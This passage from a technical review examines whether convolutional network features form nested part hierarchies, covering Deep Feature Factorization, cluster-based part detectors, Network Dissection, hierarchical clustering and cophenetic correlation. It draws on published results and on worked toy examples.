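This is the best evidence in the paper that the network's feature space separates parts. The photographs show different animals in different places, the factors were not trained on part outlines, and for cows the results are close to those of a model that was. But the experiment used a single value of k, so it doesn't show whether "head" and "leg" belong to a larger cluster.

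For five more classes they used the automatic labels and varied k from 1 to 4. Three of them show how mixed the results are:

| Class | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | car 0.29 | wheel 0.10; door/roof/window 0.22 | wheel 0.10; door/headlight/licence plate 0.24; mirror/roof/window 0.20 | wheel 0.09; headlight/licence plate 0.31; front 0.08; mirror/roof/window 0.22 |
| Bird | bird 0.40 | beak/eye/head/neck 0.13; neck/torso/wing 0.39 | beak/eye/head/neck/torso 0.30; neck/torso/wing 0.43; leg 0.02 | beak/eye/head/neck/torso 0.30; neck/torso/wing 0.44; foot/leg 0.03; neck 0.02 |
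| Motorbike | wheel 0.30 | wheel 0.38; person 0.09 | wheel 0.30; wheel 0.29; headlight 0.01 | wheel 0.33; wheel 0.17; person 0.10; background 0.13 |

The car's factors come closest to forming a tree. When k increases from 2 to 3, two factors replace the one for doors, roof and windows. One covers the upper part of the car, and the other covers the doors and lights. The bird's head factor instead expands to include the torso, as the gymnast's arm factor did.

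The motorbike has two "wheel" factors at k = 3. In the heat maps, one covers the top of the wheel and the other the bottom, a finer division than the annotators made. Collins and colleagues present this as a strength of DFF, and it shows that the annotations can hide structure. But the top and bottom of a wheel look much alike, so the network probably distinguishes them by their surroundings, such as a mudguard above and the road below.

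People appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs, and according to the text, a factor for them emerges at k = 4. In the table, however, "person" appears at k = 2, disappears at k = 3 and then returns. A cluster can't disappear and return in a tree where clusters only split. The "headlight" factor at k = 3, with an IoU of 0.01, may be the same person factor just after its coverage of people fell below half, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

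For cats, the single factor at k = 1 is labelled "eye/head/neck/nose" instead of "cat", and a torso factor appears at k = 2. Taken literally, the network's first cluster is the head, and the torso is added to it rather than split from a whole-cat cluster. But the result may come from the labelling rule, which cannot label any mask "cat" if cats fill more than half of the pixels.

The rule also matters for the aeroplane. One factor consistently finds the wheels but scores only 0.02, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the coarseness of the heat map. The size of the mask alone would explain this score, because wheels that fill 0.5% of the pixels could not score higher than 0.02 even with a perfectly sharp heat map.

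They also tested the single factor (k = 1) as a detector of whole objects, on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. They drew a box around the largest connected region of each mask and counted it as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box exceeded 0.5. On average, DFF was correct 42.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. It found 79% of the cats but only 19% of the people. The single factor therefore often fails to pick out a person in varied photographs, and the gymnast is an unusually favourable case.

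### Which layers, networks and values of k worked

On iCoseg, Collins and colleagues scored each factor by its IoU with its best-matching part, ignoring the background, and compared settings by the average score across factors. By this measure, they found that VGG-19's deeper blocks match parts better and that k works best between about 3 and 5. They repeated the fits from different starting values, so the curves include some variation between runs. The scores measure how well the factors agree with the annotations, not how well the factors at one value of k agree with those at the next.

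The masks may partly explain the preference for a small k. As k grows, the factors become more local, but each mask still covers a quarter of the pixels. A factor that fit an ankle perfectly would therefore score low, and the average would fall even if DFF kept finding real, finer parts. So the experiments don't show that the hierarchy stops being useful beyond four or five factors.

VGG-16 scored about the same as VGG-19, as did the versions of both networks with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. ResNet-101, a much deeper network of a different design, scored clearly lower. A general claim about "CNN feature space" should also hold for ResNet-101, but the choice of layer may explain its lower score. Collins and colleagues used each network's deepest convolutional layer, which for a 224-pixel image has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions in ResNet-101,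 compared with 14 by 14 in VGG-19.

Later experiments gave similar results. In *Deep Feature Factorization for Content-Based Image Retrieval and Localization*, Collins and Süsstrunk used an earlier layer of ResNet-50 whose grid is as fine as that of VGG-16's deepest convolutional layer. With this layer, ResNet-50 located buildings slightly better than VGG-16, with an IoU of 0.53 against 0.49 on photographs of Oxford and 0.69 against 0.68 on photographs of Paris. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) compared two blocks of ResNet-50 on pictures of police vans. The second-last block gave separate concepts for the bodywork, the emergency lights and the tyres. In the final block, one concept covered both the upper part of the van and buildings behind it. They note that the final block's coarser grid might explain some of the difference.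 The second-last block is probably the better place to start looking for a hierarchy in a ResNet.

### Whether anyone has repeated the test

The 2018 paper's case for a hierarchy rests on the heat maps and the labels. The paper doesn't measure nesting, compare its results with data that has clusters but no hierarchy, or test an untrained network. Later work has used the idea, and sometimes the method, without adding these checks.

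Collins's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2019), repeats the finding that parts break down into sub-parts. Its numerical tests of the heat maps are again co-segmentation and co-localisation, which measure how accurate the outlines are. In the building-search study, Collins and Süsstrunk show heat maps for k = 2 to 5 in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and observe that a larger k picks out finer concepts. They also tried values of k from 2 to 15 in the search itself. Results were worse below 4 and nearly identical from 4 upwards, but this does not show that the factors nest, because more factors can improve search whether or not they do.

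Other groups built on DFF to outline parts. Hung, Jampani and colleagues (2019), in *SCOPS*, trained a network to divide objects into parts, assuming that clusters of classifier features correspond to parts. They compared it with DFF on how well the parts together cover the whole object. Their method could not reveal the 2018 hierarchy because it pushes the directions for different parts towards right angles. If it succeeded completely, the arm direction would be equally far from the leg and torso directions, so arms and legs would not form a limb cluster.

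The police-van study comes closest to repeating the DFF experiment. Vielhaben and colleagues wrote each feature vector as a combination of a few others, used the coefficients to measure similarity, and applied spectral clustering, which looks for groups with weak links between them. They calculated the similarities once, for VGG-16's final convolutional layer, and then varied only the number of clusters, from 2 to 7. Reusing the similarities removes one source of inconsistency in DFF's separate fits. They report that some concepts subdivide while new ones emerge, such as the emergency lights, which appear once there are more than five clusters. The evidence is again a grid of pictures from one class. A standard rule for choosing the number of clusters, based on the largest gap in the similarity matrix's spectrum, gave only two, so the finer groups may not be sharply separated.

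The same study did measure distances between concepts. Wheel concepts from beach wagons, pickups, tow trucks and trailer trucks lay close together and far from the backgrounds. This result supports the idea that a part has its own region of feature space, whichever vehicle it belongs to, but it doesn't test whether a wheel cluster lies inside a vehicle cluster.

Studies that address hierarchies more explicitly have examined other questions. Fel and colleagues build their sub-concepts from crops already selected for the parent concept, and Grandien and colleagues examine sparse autoencoders for relations between general and specific concepts. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether DFF's clusters at one value of k lie inside its clusters at the previous value. Such a test would need little computing time. Collins and colleagues released their code, and the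 factorisation took less than a millisecond per image on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card.

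## Finding out what a cluster stands for

Nested clusters form a hierarchy of parts only if each cluster stands for a part. DFF labels a factor with every part it mostly covers, so the gymnast's "limbs" were labelled "arm/leg/head". A stricter test is to use the cluster as a detector. If it stands for wheels, the patches closest to its centre should show wheels, including in photographs that weren't used to form the cluster.

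### Clusters as part detectors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, ran this test on VGG-16, using photographs of six kinds of vehicle cropped to the vehicle. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction counted, and ran k-means separately for each kind of vehicle. They began with as many clusters as the layer has channels and then merged similar ones. In the layer they used most, at the end of the network's fourth block, this left between 176 clusters for cars and 257 for motorbikes. They call these clusters "visual concepts".

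To score a cluster, they ranked patches in test photographs by their distance from its centre. A detection counted as correct if it fell within about 56 pixels of the annotated spot, a generous margin for images whose shorter side is 224 pixels. Average precision (AP) summarises the ranking, and equals 1 if the detector finds every instance before making a mistake. Suppose a photograph has two wheels and the ranked detections are a hit, a miss and a hit. The precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is their mean, 0.83.

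Their first annotations came from PASCAL3D+, a collection that marks a few keypoints on each vehicle. For each keypoint they compared the best cluster with the best single channel and with a classifier trained on labelled keypoints. These are the AP scores for cars:

| Keypoint | Best single channel | Best cluster | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Windscreen | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
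| Rear window | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Headlight | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Rear light | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Front | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Side | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The clusters do better than single channels on every keypoint except the rear window. Their scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 176 clusters, but selecting the best of 512 channels inflates the single-channel scores in the same way.

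Keypoints cover only a small area of a car, so most clusters had no keypoint to match. Wang and colleagues therefore had annotators draw boxes around parts that together cover most of each vehicle, in about 10,000 images. On these denser annotations, the best clusters had a higher mean AP than the best channels: 0.53 versus 0.36 on cars, 0.37 versus 0.28 on aeroplanes, and 0.83 versus 0.75 on bicycles.

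However, some of the annotated "parts" are closer to views. The list includes "nose pointing to the right" for aeroplanes and "front bumper and ground" for cars, because the researchers defined each part as one visual pattern. A high score on such an item shows that the cluster is consistent, but not that it would still respond to the nose if the aeroplane faced the other way.

Viewpoint mattered a lot. When the researchers sorted the car photographs into five viewing directions and kept the best direction for each keypoint, the clusters' mean AP rose from 0.45 to 0.67. Choosing the best of five would raise the score a little even if viewpoint had no effect, and the supervised classifier also improved, from 0.58 to 0.78. Still, many of the clusters looked specific to one view when the researchers inspected them. In a tree, a wheel cluster might therefore divide into wheels seen from the side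 and wheels seen at an angle, which would be a real division in feature space but one based on the camera's position.

The scores also depended on the layer. The best cluster for windscreens scored 0.51 in the fourth block and 0.61 at the end of the fifth, while the best one for wheels dropped from 0.92 to 0.83. Wang and colleagues attribute this to size, with deeper layers better suited to bigger parts. This makes the 2018 claim harder to support, because it requires good clusters for a whole body and for an arm in the same layer.

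### Clusters that cover several parts

For cars, there were about five times as many clusters as annotated parts, so finding the best cluster for each part left most clusters unexplained. The researchers then looked for the part, or the set of two to four parts, that each cluster detected best. Most clusters matched one, two or three parts. When a cluster matched several parts, they often looked alike. One car cluster covered side and front windows, and another covered the lower edge of the car and a strip of ground, seen from the side or front.

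The AP scores rose considerably under this more lenient rule, but they are less convincing than the examples because some of the rise is automatic. A list of 35 car parts contains 59,500 possible sets of two to four, so a cluster could easily match one of them by chance. Adding a part to the set also turns some false detections into correct ones.

Most of the clusters that still scored badly stood for background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks under trains. They appeared even though the researchers had cropped every photograph to the vehicle. A few had no obvious meaning.

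Several clusters could also correspond to the same part, so the match between clusters and parts is many-to-many. Wang and colleagues briefly mention follow-up work in which they found that such clusters typically covered different, overlapping regions of the part, and that combining them raised the AP by 0.25 on average.

This makes any tree harder to interpret. The researchers note that the centre of a bicycle wheel looks much like the chain ring, the toothed disc that the pedals turn. If the clusters for these two parts merged, the parent cluster would stand for "round things with spokes or teeth", which doesn't correspond to any larger part of the bicycle. The tree wouldn't show how the bicycle is put together, even though every leaf would be a real part. A "limb" cluster raises the same doubt, because arms and legs also look alike.

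### Parts in single channels

Other studies looked for parts in individual channels, which these papers call filters or units. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, after further training to locate objects. They used 105 parts from 16 classes in PASCAL-Part. They made detection easier by searching only inside the box around each object, testing on photographs from the training set, and training a regression for each channel and part to turn the channel's peaks into boxes of the right size. Without the regression, the mean AP of the best single channels fell from 19.0% to 6.1%.

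Because a part's appearance varies, they also let a search algorithm pick the best group of channels for each part and pooled the group's detections. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.4. The results for people and horses in the last convolutional layer were:

| Part | AP of best channel (%) | AP of best group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person, head | 58.2 | 58.2 |
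| Person, hair | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Person, arm | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Person, foot | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Horse, torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Horse, leg | 23.4 | 33.0 |
| Horse, head | 16.1 | 27.7 |
| Horse, ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having "emerged" if its best group exceeded 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts did. AP was higher for large parts (its correlation with size was 0.7) and for parts whose removal from the image most reduced the network's score for the object. The human arm fell well short of the threshold, which is discouraging for a hierarchy whose last step is "arms". But an arm bent across a torso is hard to fit with a box, and pooling detections is cruder than combining channels into a direction, as DFF does.

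The share of parts detected depends heavily on what counts as detection. When a group only had to find more than half of a part's instances, regardless of false alarms, 71 of the 105 parts passed. The researchers also showed annotators the ten strongest responses of each channel for each class and asked whether at least seven showed the same thing. By this test, 59 of the 105 parts had a channel, as did 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including a bicycle's hub, spokes and tyre. The gap between 59 and 34 suggests that naming a cluster from only its strongest responses can be misleading.

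For an average class, the annotators linked only 7% of the channels to a part. Another 3% responded to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The rest followed no pattern the annotators could name. Even a clear label might apply to only one class. One channel responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. These are all at the bottom of the object, so perhaps the channel responds to whatever supports the object, but the researchers didn't settle on an explanation.

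Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling in *Network Dissection*. They built a collection of images with outlines or labels for 1,197 concepts, including 234 kinds of part. For each channel, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations across the collection and compared the resulting regions with every concept. They named the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, and counted it as a detector if that IoU exceeded 0.04. The threshold is this low because the method marks so little of each image, which limits the possible IoU, as the fixed mask size did for DFF.

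*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, reports that human raters could interpret 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Only 16 of these channels detected parts, while 114 detected whole objects. Part detectors were therefore 6% of all 256 channels, close to the 7% in the earlier study, though the two networks were trained differently and the researchers counted differently. Raters agreed with 75% of the automatic labels on part channels, and with 88% of the labels other people had written.

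In a later study with a larger vocabulary, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a VGG-16 scene classifier. Its last convolutional layer had channels for 51 kinds of object but only 22 kinds of part. The number of kinds of part peaked at 25, two layers earlier. To test whether the labelled channels mattered to the classifier, they switched off the four most important ones for "ski resort", which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy in telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A scene classifier uses whole objects the way an object classifier uses parts, which may be why parts are scarce.

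A shortage of part channels doesn't rule out part clusters. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the feature space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a blend of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although a network adjusted for the rotation would classify every image exactly as before. But a rotation leaves all distances and angles between feature vectors unchanged, so any cluster based on them survives intact. Counting channels therefore can't settle whether arms and legs form a cluster. (NMF is a special case, because a rotation introduces negative numbers. DFF depends on the original channels in a way that k-means doesn't.)

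### Near cars and far cars

A cluster can have clear, repeatable sub-clusters that don't stand for parts. The best example is in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023). Most methods that look for a named concept, such as "car", fit a single direction in feature space to all the example photographs. The researchers suspected that this averages away real differences, so they fitted a separate vector to each photograph.

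Each vector has one weight per channel. Fitting starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them until the weighted sum of the channels' activation maps is high inside the cars' outlines and low outside. The researchers then clustered the vectors from different photographs into a tree.

They applied this to six networks. Three were CNNs (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and YOLOv5), and three (ViT, SWIN and DETR) used transformers, a newer design in which image patches exchange information directly. YOLOv5 and DETR locate objects, while the other four classify whole images. The photographs came from MS COCO and PASCAL VOC, two general collections in which objects are outlined, and from a set of 165 pictures of capybaras, an animal that was not in the networks' training data.

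In YOLOv5 and DETR, the car vectors divided into near, middle-distance and far cars. In the four classifiers, only near and middle-distance groups appeared. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were trained on few distant cars, because ImageNet's photographs usually centre on one object, and that their deep layers are too coarse to show them. The researchers chose by hand where to cut each tree, so the number of groups partly depends on that choice. Vectors for "person" also grouped by distance, pose, clothing and activity, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

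A far car is a variant of a car, not a part of one, and a person on skis is likewise a variant of a person. This method could not have found parts, because each vector describes the full outlines of the cars in a photograph. Dividing a set of such vectors can only produce smaller sets of photographs. The vectors also depend on what surrounds the object, since the fitting procedure separates each car from its own background, so some of the sub-clusters may reflect roads and car parks as much as cars.

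The study's main numerical check was purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. A cluster of six cars, three trucks and a bus has a purity of 0.6. The researchers built trees from several categories together and followed each branch downwards until its purity passed 0.8 or splitting it would give clusters smaller than 5% of the sample. They repeated this 50 times with different samples. The average purity in each network's best layer was:

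| Network | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| SWIN | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DETR | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| EfficientNet | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| ViT | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In most of these networks, fewer than half of the MS COCO vectors belonged to their cluster's main category. Clusters often mixed cars, trucks and buses, partly because "truck" includes vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and partly because annotators had given some vehicles two labels. Even a purity of 1 would not show whether a cluster stands for a part or a whole object. A cluster of distant cars and a cluster of car wheels could both be pure, because everything in them carries the label "car".

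The same problem can arise with DFF or k-means, even though they group patches instead of whole objects. A limb cluster might split into bare and clothed limbs, or into sharp and blurred ones. Someone expecting a split into arms and legs could easily miss that the limbs were divided by clothing if most of the bare limbs in the photographs were arms.

### Labelling each sub-cluster

Before calling a tree a part hierarchy, a researcher should give every sub-cluster in it one of five labels:

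| Label | What the patches have in common | What happens on a single object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | The same piece of different objects | Appears alongside its siblings, in a different place | Car wheel |
| Variant | The same thing in one size, style or setting | Usually appears instead of its siblings | Far car |
| Viewpoint | The same thing from one direction | Gives way to a sibling as the object turns | Aeroplane nose pointing right |
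| Background | Surroundings | Lies outside the object's outline | Sky, railway track |
| Mixture | Different things that look alike | Appears in several unrelated places | Wheel centre and chain ring |

The third column is the most useful for separating parts from variants, and checking it requires only outlines of whole objects. A gymnast has arms and legs at the same time, so clusters for both should usually be active within her outline. A single car is either near or far, so clusters for near and far cars should rarely both be active within its outline. If two sibling clusters almost never occur on the same object, they are probably variants or viewpoints, even if their best patches look like parts. Photographs with several objects need an outline for each one, since a street can contain both near and far cars.

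Position can help identify clusters that stand for background. Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, used position to choose part detectors from a CNN's channels without any part labels. They located each channel's strongest response in every photograph and kept the channels whose responses stayed at a steady offset from a common reference point, allowing a different arrangement for each view. In photographs of birds, a channel that responds to leaves tends to fail this test because the leaves aren't in a fixed place relative to the bird. The test suits birds better than gymnasts, whose hands may be above the head in one photograph and on the floor in the next, so an unsteady position is a reason to examine a cluster more closely but not enough to discard it.

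People who haven't seen the tree should label each cluster, using patches drawn at random from the whole cluster, including its edges. At least two people should label some of the same clusters. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this for one class, their two annotators chose the same type of answer 79% of the time, so some disagreement is normal. If a collection with part outlines is available, the detection scores described above can confirm the labels on new photographs.

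The links in the tree also need checking. A branch supports a part hierarchy only if the child is a piece of whatever the parent stands for, as a hub is a piece of a wheel. If "wheel" divides into front-facing and side-facing wheels, the children are viewpoints of the same part, so the part hierarchy stops there. It is best to publish the labels for the whole tree, including the background and the mixtures, because among a couple of hundred clusters it is easy to find a handful that look like a body, its limbs and its arms.

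## Building a tree from convolutional features

Because DFF fits each k separately, a researcher has to work out which fine factor belongs to which coarse one. Hierarchical clustering algorithms avoid this step because they build the tree by merging small groups or splitting large ones. However, the clusters in such a tree are nested whatever the data look like, so nesting alone is no longer evidence that the concepts form a hierarchy.

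### Merging from the bottom up

Agglomerative clustering starts with each feature vector in a cluster of its own:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of clusters.
2. Merge the closest pair.
3. Measure the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one cluster is left.

For n vectors this takes n − 1 merges. Researchers usually draw the result as a dendrogram, a tree in which two branches join at the height where the algorithm merged their clusters. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of clusters, and a lower cut gives more clusters.

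Once clusters contain more than one vector, the algorithm needs a rule, called a linkage, for measuring the distance between clusters. Average linkage takes the mean distance over all pairs with one vector from each cluster. Ward linkage picks the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters. Merging clusters of a and b vectors whose centres are a distance d apart adds ab/(a + b) × d² to this total.

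The gymnast table from the first section has eight vectors, so it takes seven merges:

| Merge | Height with average linkage | Ward cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same part in the two photographs (four merges) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Arms with legs | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Limbs with torsos | 4.4 | 24.2 |
| Body with mats | 9.4 | 126.3 |

Average linkage and Ward's method build the same tree here, but the gaps between merges look very different. The last merge is about 4 times as high as the arm–leg merge with average linkage and 28 times as high with Ward's method. Much of this difference arises because Ward's method squares the distances, and taking the square root of its merge heights lowers the ratio to about 5.

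Software packages differ in which version they report. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, compared common implementations and found that only some require squared distances as input, and only some take the square root of the heights. The first difference is more serious, because the tree can be very different if a program requires squared distances and the user supplies ordinary ones. Anyone who reports a large gap in a Ward tree should therefore say which version produced it.

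The increase in within-cluster sum of squares that Ward linkage minimises also grows with the size of the clusters. Merging two single vectors one unit apart increases the sum by 0.5, while merging two clusters of 100 vectors each, with centres one unit apart, increases it by 50. Large regions such as walls and floors therefore tend to join late, and differences in size can produce a tree even when the data have no hierarchy.

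Average linkage works with any distance, including one based on the angle between vectors. Ward's formula assumes straight-line distances, but these also depend on angles if every vector is scaled to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

Memory is the main practical limit. A thousand photographs give 196,000 vectors at VGG-19's deepest convolutional layer, or about 19 billion pairs. A researcher can draw a random sample of the vectors, or run k-means first and build the tree from its centres. Building a separate tree for each photograph takes the least memory, but such trees can't show whether arms in different photographs belong together, which the 2018 claim depends on.

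### Splitting from the top down

A tree can also be built from the top down. The simplest method runs k-means with k = 2 on all the vectors, then repeatedly on each resulting cluster, and stops when the clusters are small or uniform enough. It does not require the full list of pairs, so it can handle many more vectors. On the toy vectors, the best splits separate the mats from the body, then the torsos from the limbs, then the arms from the legs, which gives the same tree built in reverse order.

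Neither approach can undo a mistake. If an early split puts half of the arms with the torsos and the other half with the legs, no later split can reunite them. A bad early merge is also permanent. A top-down tree built with k-means may also change from one run to the next, because k-means depends on its starting values.

Both approaches guarantee nesting. Going from four clusters to five divides one cluster and leaves the other three unchanged, so every fine cluster lies inside a coarse one. This happens even when the data contain no boundaries, as in the earlier example of six vectors spaced evenly from hip to fingertip. Separate k-means fits with k = 2 and k = 3 give clusters that don't nest, but repeated splitting divides the vectors into two groups of three, then divides each group into a pair and a single vector.

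The algorithm that builds this kind of tree always nests clusters, so finding the arm cluster inside the limb cluster is not by itself evidence of a hierarchy in the features. The data determine only which clusters merge first and how much higher the next merge is.

### What the heights can show

A tree can reproduce a set of distances exactly only if they satisfy the ultrametric condition. For any three points i, j and k,

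d(i, j) ≤ max{d(i, k), d(k, j)}.

For a tree to represent the distances among three parts exactly, the two largest distances must be equal. Merge heights in an average-linkage or Ward tree always satisfy this. If arms and legs merge first, for example, both join the torso at the same later merge. Distances between real feature vectors almost never satisfy it exactly, so it is more useful to measure how much the tree distorts them.

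Researchers usually measure how well a tree preserves the original distances between feature vectors with the cophenetic correlation. The cophenetic distance between two vectors is the height at which the tree first puts them in the same cluster. The cophenetic correlation is the Pearson correlation between these heights and the original distances across all pairs of vectors. A value of 1 means that the heights increase exactly linearly with the distances.

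Suppose a researcher has one vector each for arm, leg and torso, and uses average linkage. Here are two invented cases:

| | Clear hierarchy | Almost none |
|---|---|---|
| Arm–leg distance | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Arm–torso distance | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Leg–torso distance | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Height where arm and leg merge | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Height where the torso joins | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Cophenetic correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
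| Gap between merges, as a share of the upper height | 67% | 7% |

In the first case the limb cluster is real, since arms are three times as close to legs as to torsos. In the second, the three vectors are almost equally far apart, and a slightly different set of photographs could easily reverse the order of their distances. But average linkage produces a tree with the same branches, and the correlation is still 0.87.

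The correlation is high because it ignores the absolute size of the differences. Distances of 0.400, 0.402 and 0.404 would also give 0.87. With only three vectors, average linkage cannot produce a correlation below 0.5. The ultrametric condition has a similar weakness, because three equal distances satisfy it even though they contain no limb cluster. The relative gap in the last row is better evidence than either measure.

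In bigger trees, the correlation mostly reflects the largest distances. For the eight toy vectors it is 0.98, and removing the limb level, so that arms, legs and torsos all join at a height of about 3.7, lowers it only to 0.96. The correlation is high almost entirely because the mats are far from the body parts and the two copies of each part are close together. To test for a limb cluster, a researcher should measure the gap within the body branch and rebuild the tree from different random halves of the photographs to see how often arms join legs first.

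There is no agreed threshold for a good correlation either. The MathWorks documentation for MATLAB, a mathematical software package, illustrates the calculation with a tree of exam grades. It describes the resulting correlation of 0.63 as moderately high and the tree as a reasonably good representation, even though there is no obvious reason for exam grades to form nested groups.

### Ward trees from classifier features

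In *Discovering Semantic Granularities in Images through Clustering of Pretrained Visual Representations*, Dai (2026) applied Ward linkage directly to features from four pretrained networks, without training them further. Three were CNNs trained to classify ImageNet photographs (EfficientNet-B0, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50). The fourth, SAM 2, was trained on outlined regions to segment whatever a user points at.

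Dai's method clusters each photograph separately. For each CNN, it stacks the channels of three deep layers on a common grid 64 positions high and gives every channel the same mean and spread. It applies singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to reduce each position to k numbers. It then runs Ward linkage on the positions and cuts the tree into k clusters.

With EfficientNet-B0, one photograph of a child and a basin divides as follows:

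| k | What separates |
|---|---|
| 2 | The child and basin, together, from the background |
| 3 | The child from the basin |
| 4 | The child's necktie from the rest of the child |
| 5 | The child's head from the rest of the body |

This looks a lot like the gymnast's sequence. The head separates from the body in a network that had no labels for heads, and in a photograph of a painter it separates at k = 4. But the first part to split off within the child is a piece of clothing, the tie. If a single tree produced all four rows, the head and body would be closer to each other than either is to the tie, a grouping that reflects appearance more than anatomy.

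The hierarchy is less tidy for a street scene. At k = 2, vehicles, billboards and people form one cluster. The billboards separate at k = 3 and split further at k = 4, and the people separate from the vehicles at k = 5. According to Dai, the regions get worse at k = 6, so the clustering never separates body parts in this photograph.

It's also doubtful that the rows come from a single tree. Dai describes cutting one tree at different heights, but also sets the number of dimensions equal to k. The positions then have four coordinates at k = 4 and five at k = 5, so their distances change and each k needs its own tree. An extra coordinate can change which parts merge first. If an arm, a leg and a torso lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), the arm is closer to the torso. Adding a third coordinate of 4 for the torso and 0 for the others puts the arm closer to the leg.

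Changing the number of dimensions with k seems to matter. On the painter photograph, Dai compared k dimensions with a fixed 3 or 12 and found that k dimensions gave much better-defined clusters across the range of k. A fixed number would have allowed a single tree. Separate trees don't guarantee nesting, so nesting would be a finding, but Dai doesn't measure whether the clusters at one k lie inside those at the previous k.

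Dai's main scores come from two standard collections, VOC 2012 and COCO 2017. The scoring pairs each cluster with at most one annotated mask, choosing the pairs that give the highest total IoU, and then averages the IoU. Clusters or masks without a partner count as zero. The results, in per cent, were:

| Method | VOC 2012 | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, k chosen automatically | 54.1 | 32.5 |
| Dai, k set from the number of annotated masks | 56.3 | 34.9 |
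| DiffCut, which uses features from an image generator | 65.2 | 34.1 |

These are respectable results for a method not trained on the task, but the masks outline objects, not their parts. COCO labels ties, for example, but not heads. In the street scene, the score falls from 0.47 at k = 2 to 0.29 at k = 4, and Dai attributes the low scores to the billboards, which have no masks. A tree that correctly divided every person into head, torso and limbs would also lose points, because those parts have no masks either. So the scores support the upper levels of such trees but can't be used to judge the lower ones.

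Dai also compared the four networks using the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when a position is much nearer to its own cluster than to the next one. For each k, Dai calculated the share of positions scoring above 0.7, then divided the average of this share over a range of k by its variation. On the painter photograph, this ratio exceeded 6 for eight ranges with EfficientNet-B0, one with ResNet-50, and none with GoogLeNet or SAM 2. Around 100 other images gave a similar impression.

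This suggests that a tree found in one ImageNet classifier may not appear in another. But the choice of layers could explain some of the difference, because Dai reports a comparison of layer combinations only for EfficientNet-B0. Dai set no general threshold for the ratio and warns that regions that merely look alike can score well.

### Nested part masks from merged patches

Two related systems build trees of image regions and do have results on parts. UnSAM, introduced in *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024), learns to segment images without human annotations. It first needs a supply of masks to learn from, and makes them in two stages. An existing unsupervised method outlines whole objects, and UnSAM then divides each object by merging patches:

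1. Crop the object, resize it to 256 by 256 pixels, and get a feature vector for each patch from DINO, a model trained without labels.
2. Find the two most similar neighbouring patches that belong to different clusters, and merge those clusters.
3. Give the merged cluster the average of the two vectors, weighted by cluster size.
4. Continue until no neighbouring pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, and save the clusters as masks.
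5. Lower the threshold to 0.5 and carry on merging, then repeat down to 0.1.

The clusters at 0.5 are unions of those at 0.6, so the masks are guaranteed to nest until a later step cleans up their edges. The pipeline produces 334 masks per image on average.

The DINO model in this step is a transformer, so the merging describes a transformer's feature space. UnSAM later uses a CNN, ResNet-50, as part of a segmentation model trained to reproduce the masks. That model found many more parts than SAM (the predecessor of SAM 2), which learned from human annotations. Average recall is the share of annotated regions a model finds, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. On PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined parts, UnSAM's model reached up to 52.7%, compared with 28.3% for SAM. On PACO, which covers parts of everyday objects, the figures were 29.7% and 18.1%.

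A CNN can therefore learn to outline parts from examples derived from a transformer's features. This doesn't show whether an ordinary classifier arranges its features that way. Recall also doesn't penalise extra masks, and a model gets credit for finding an arm whether or not it places the arm inside a body.

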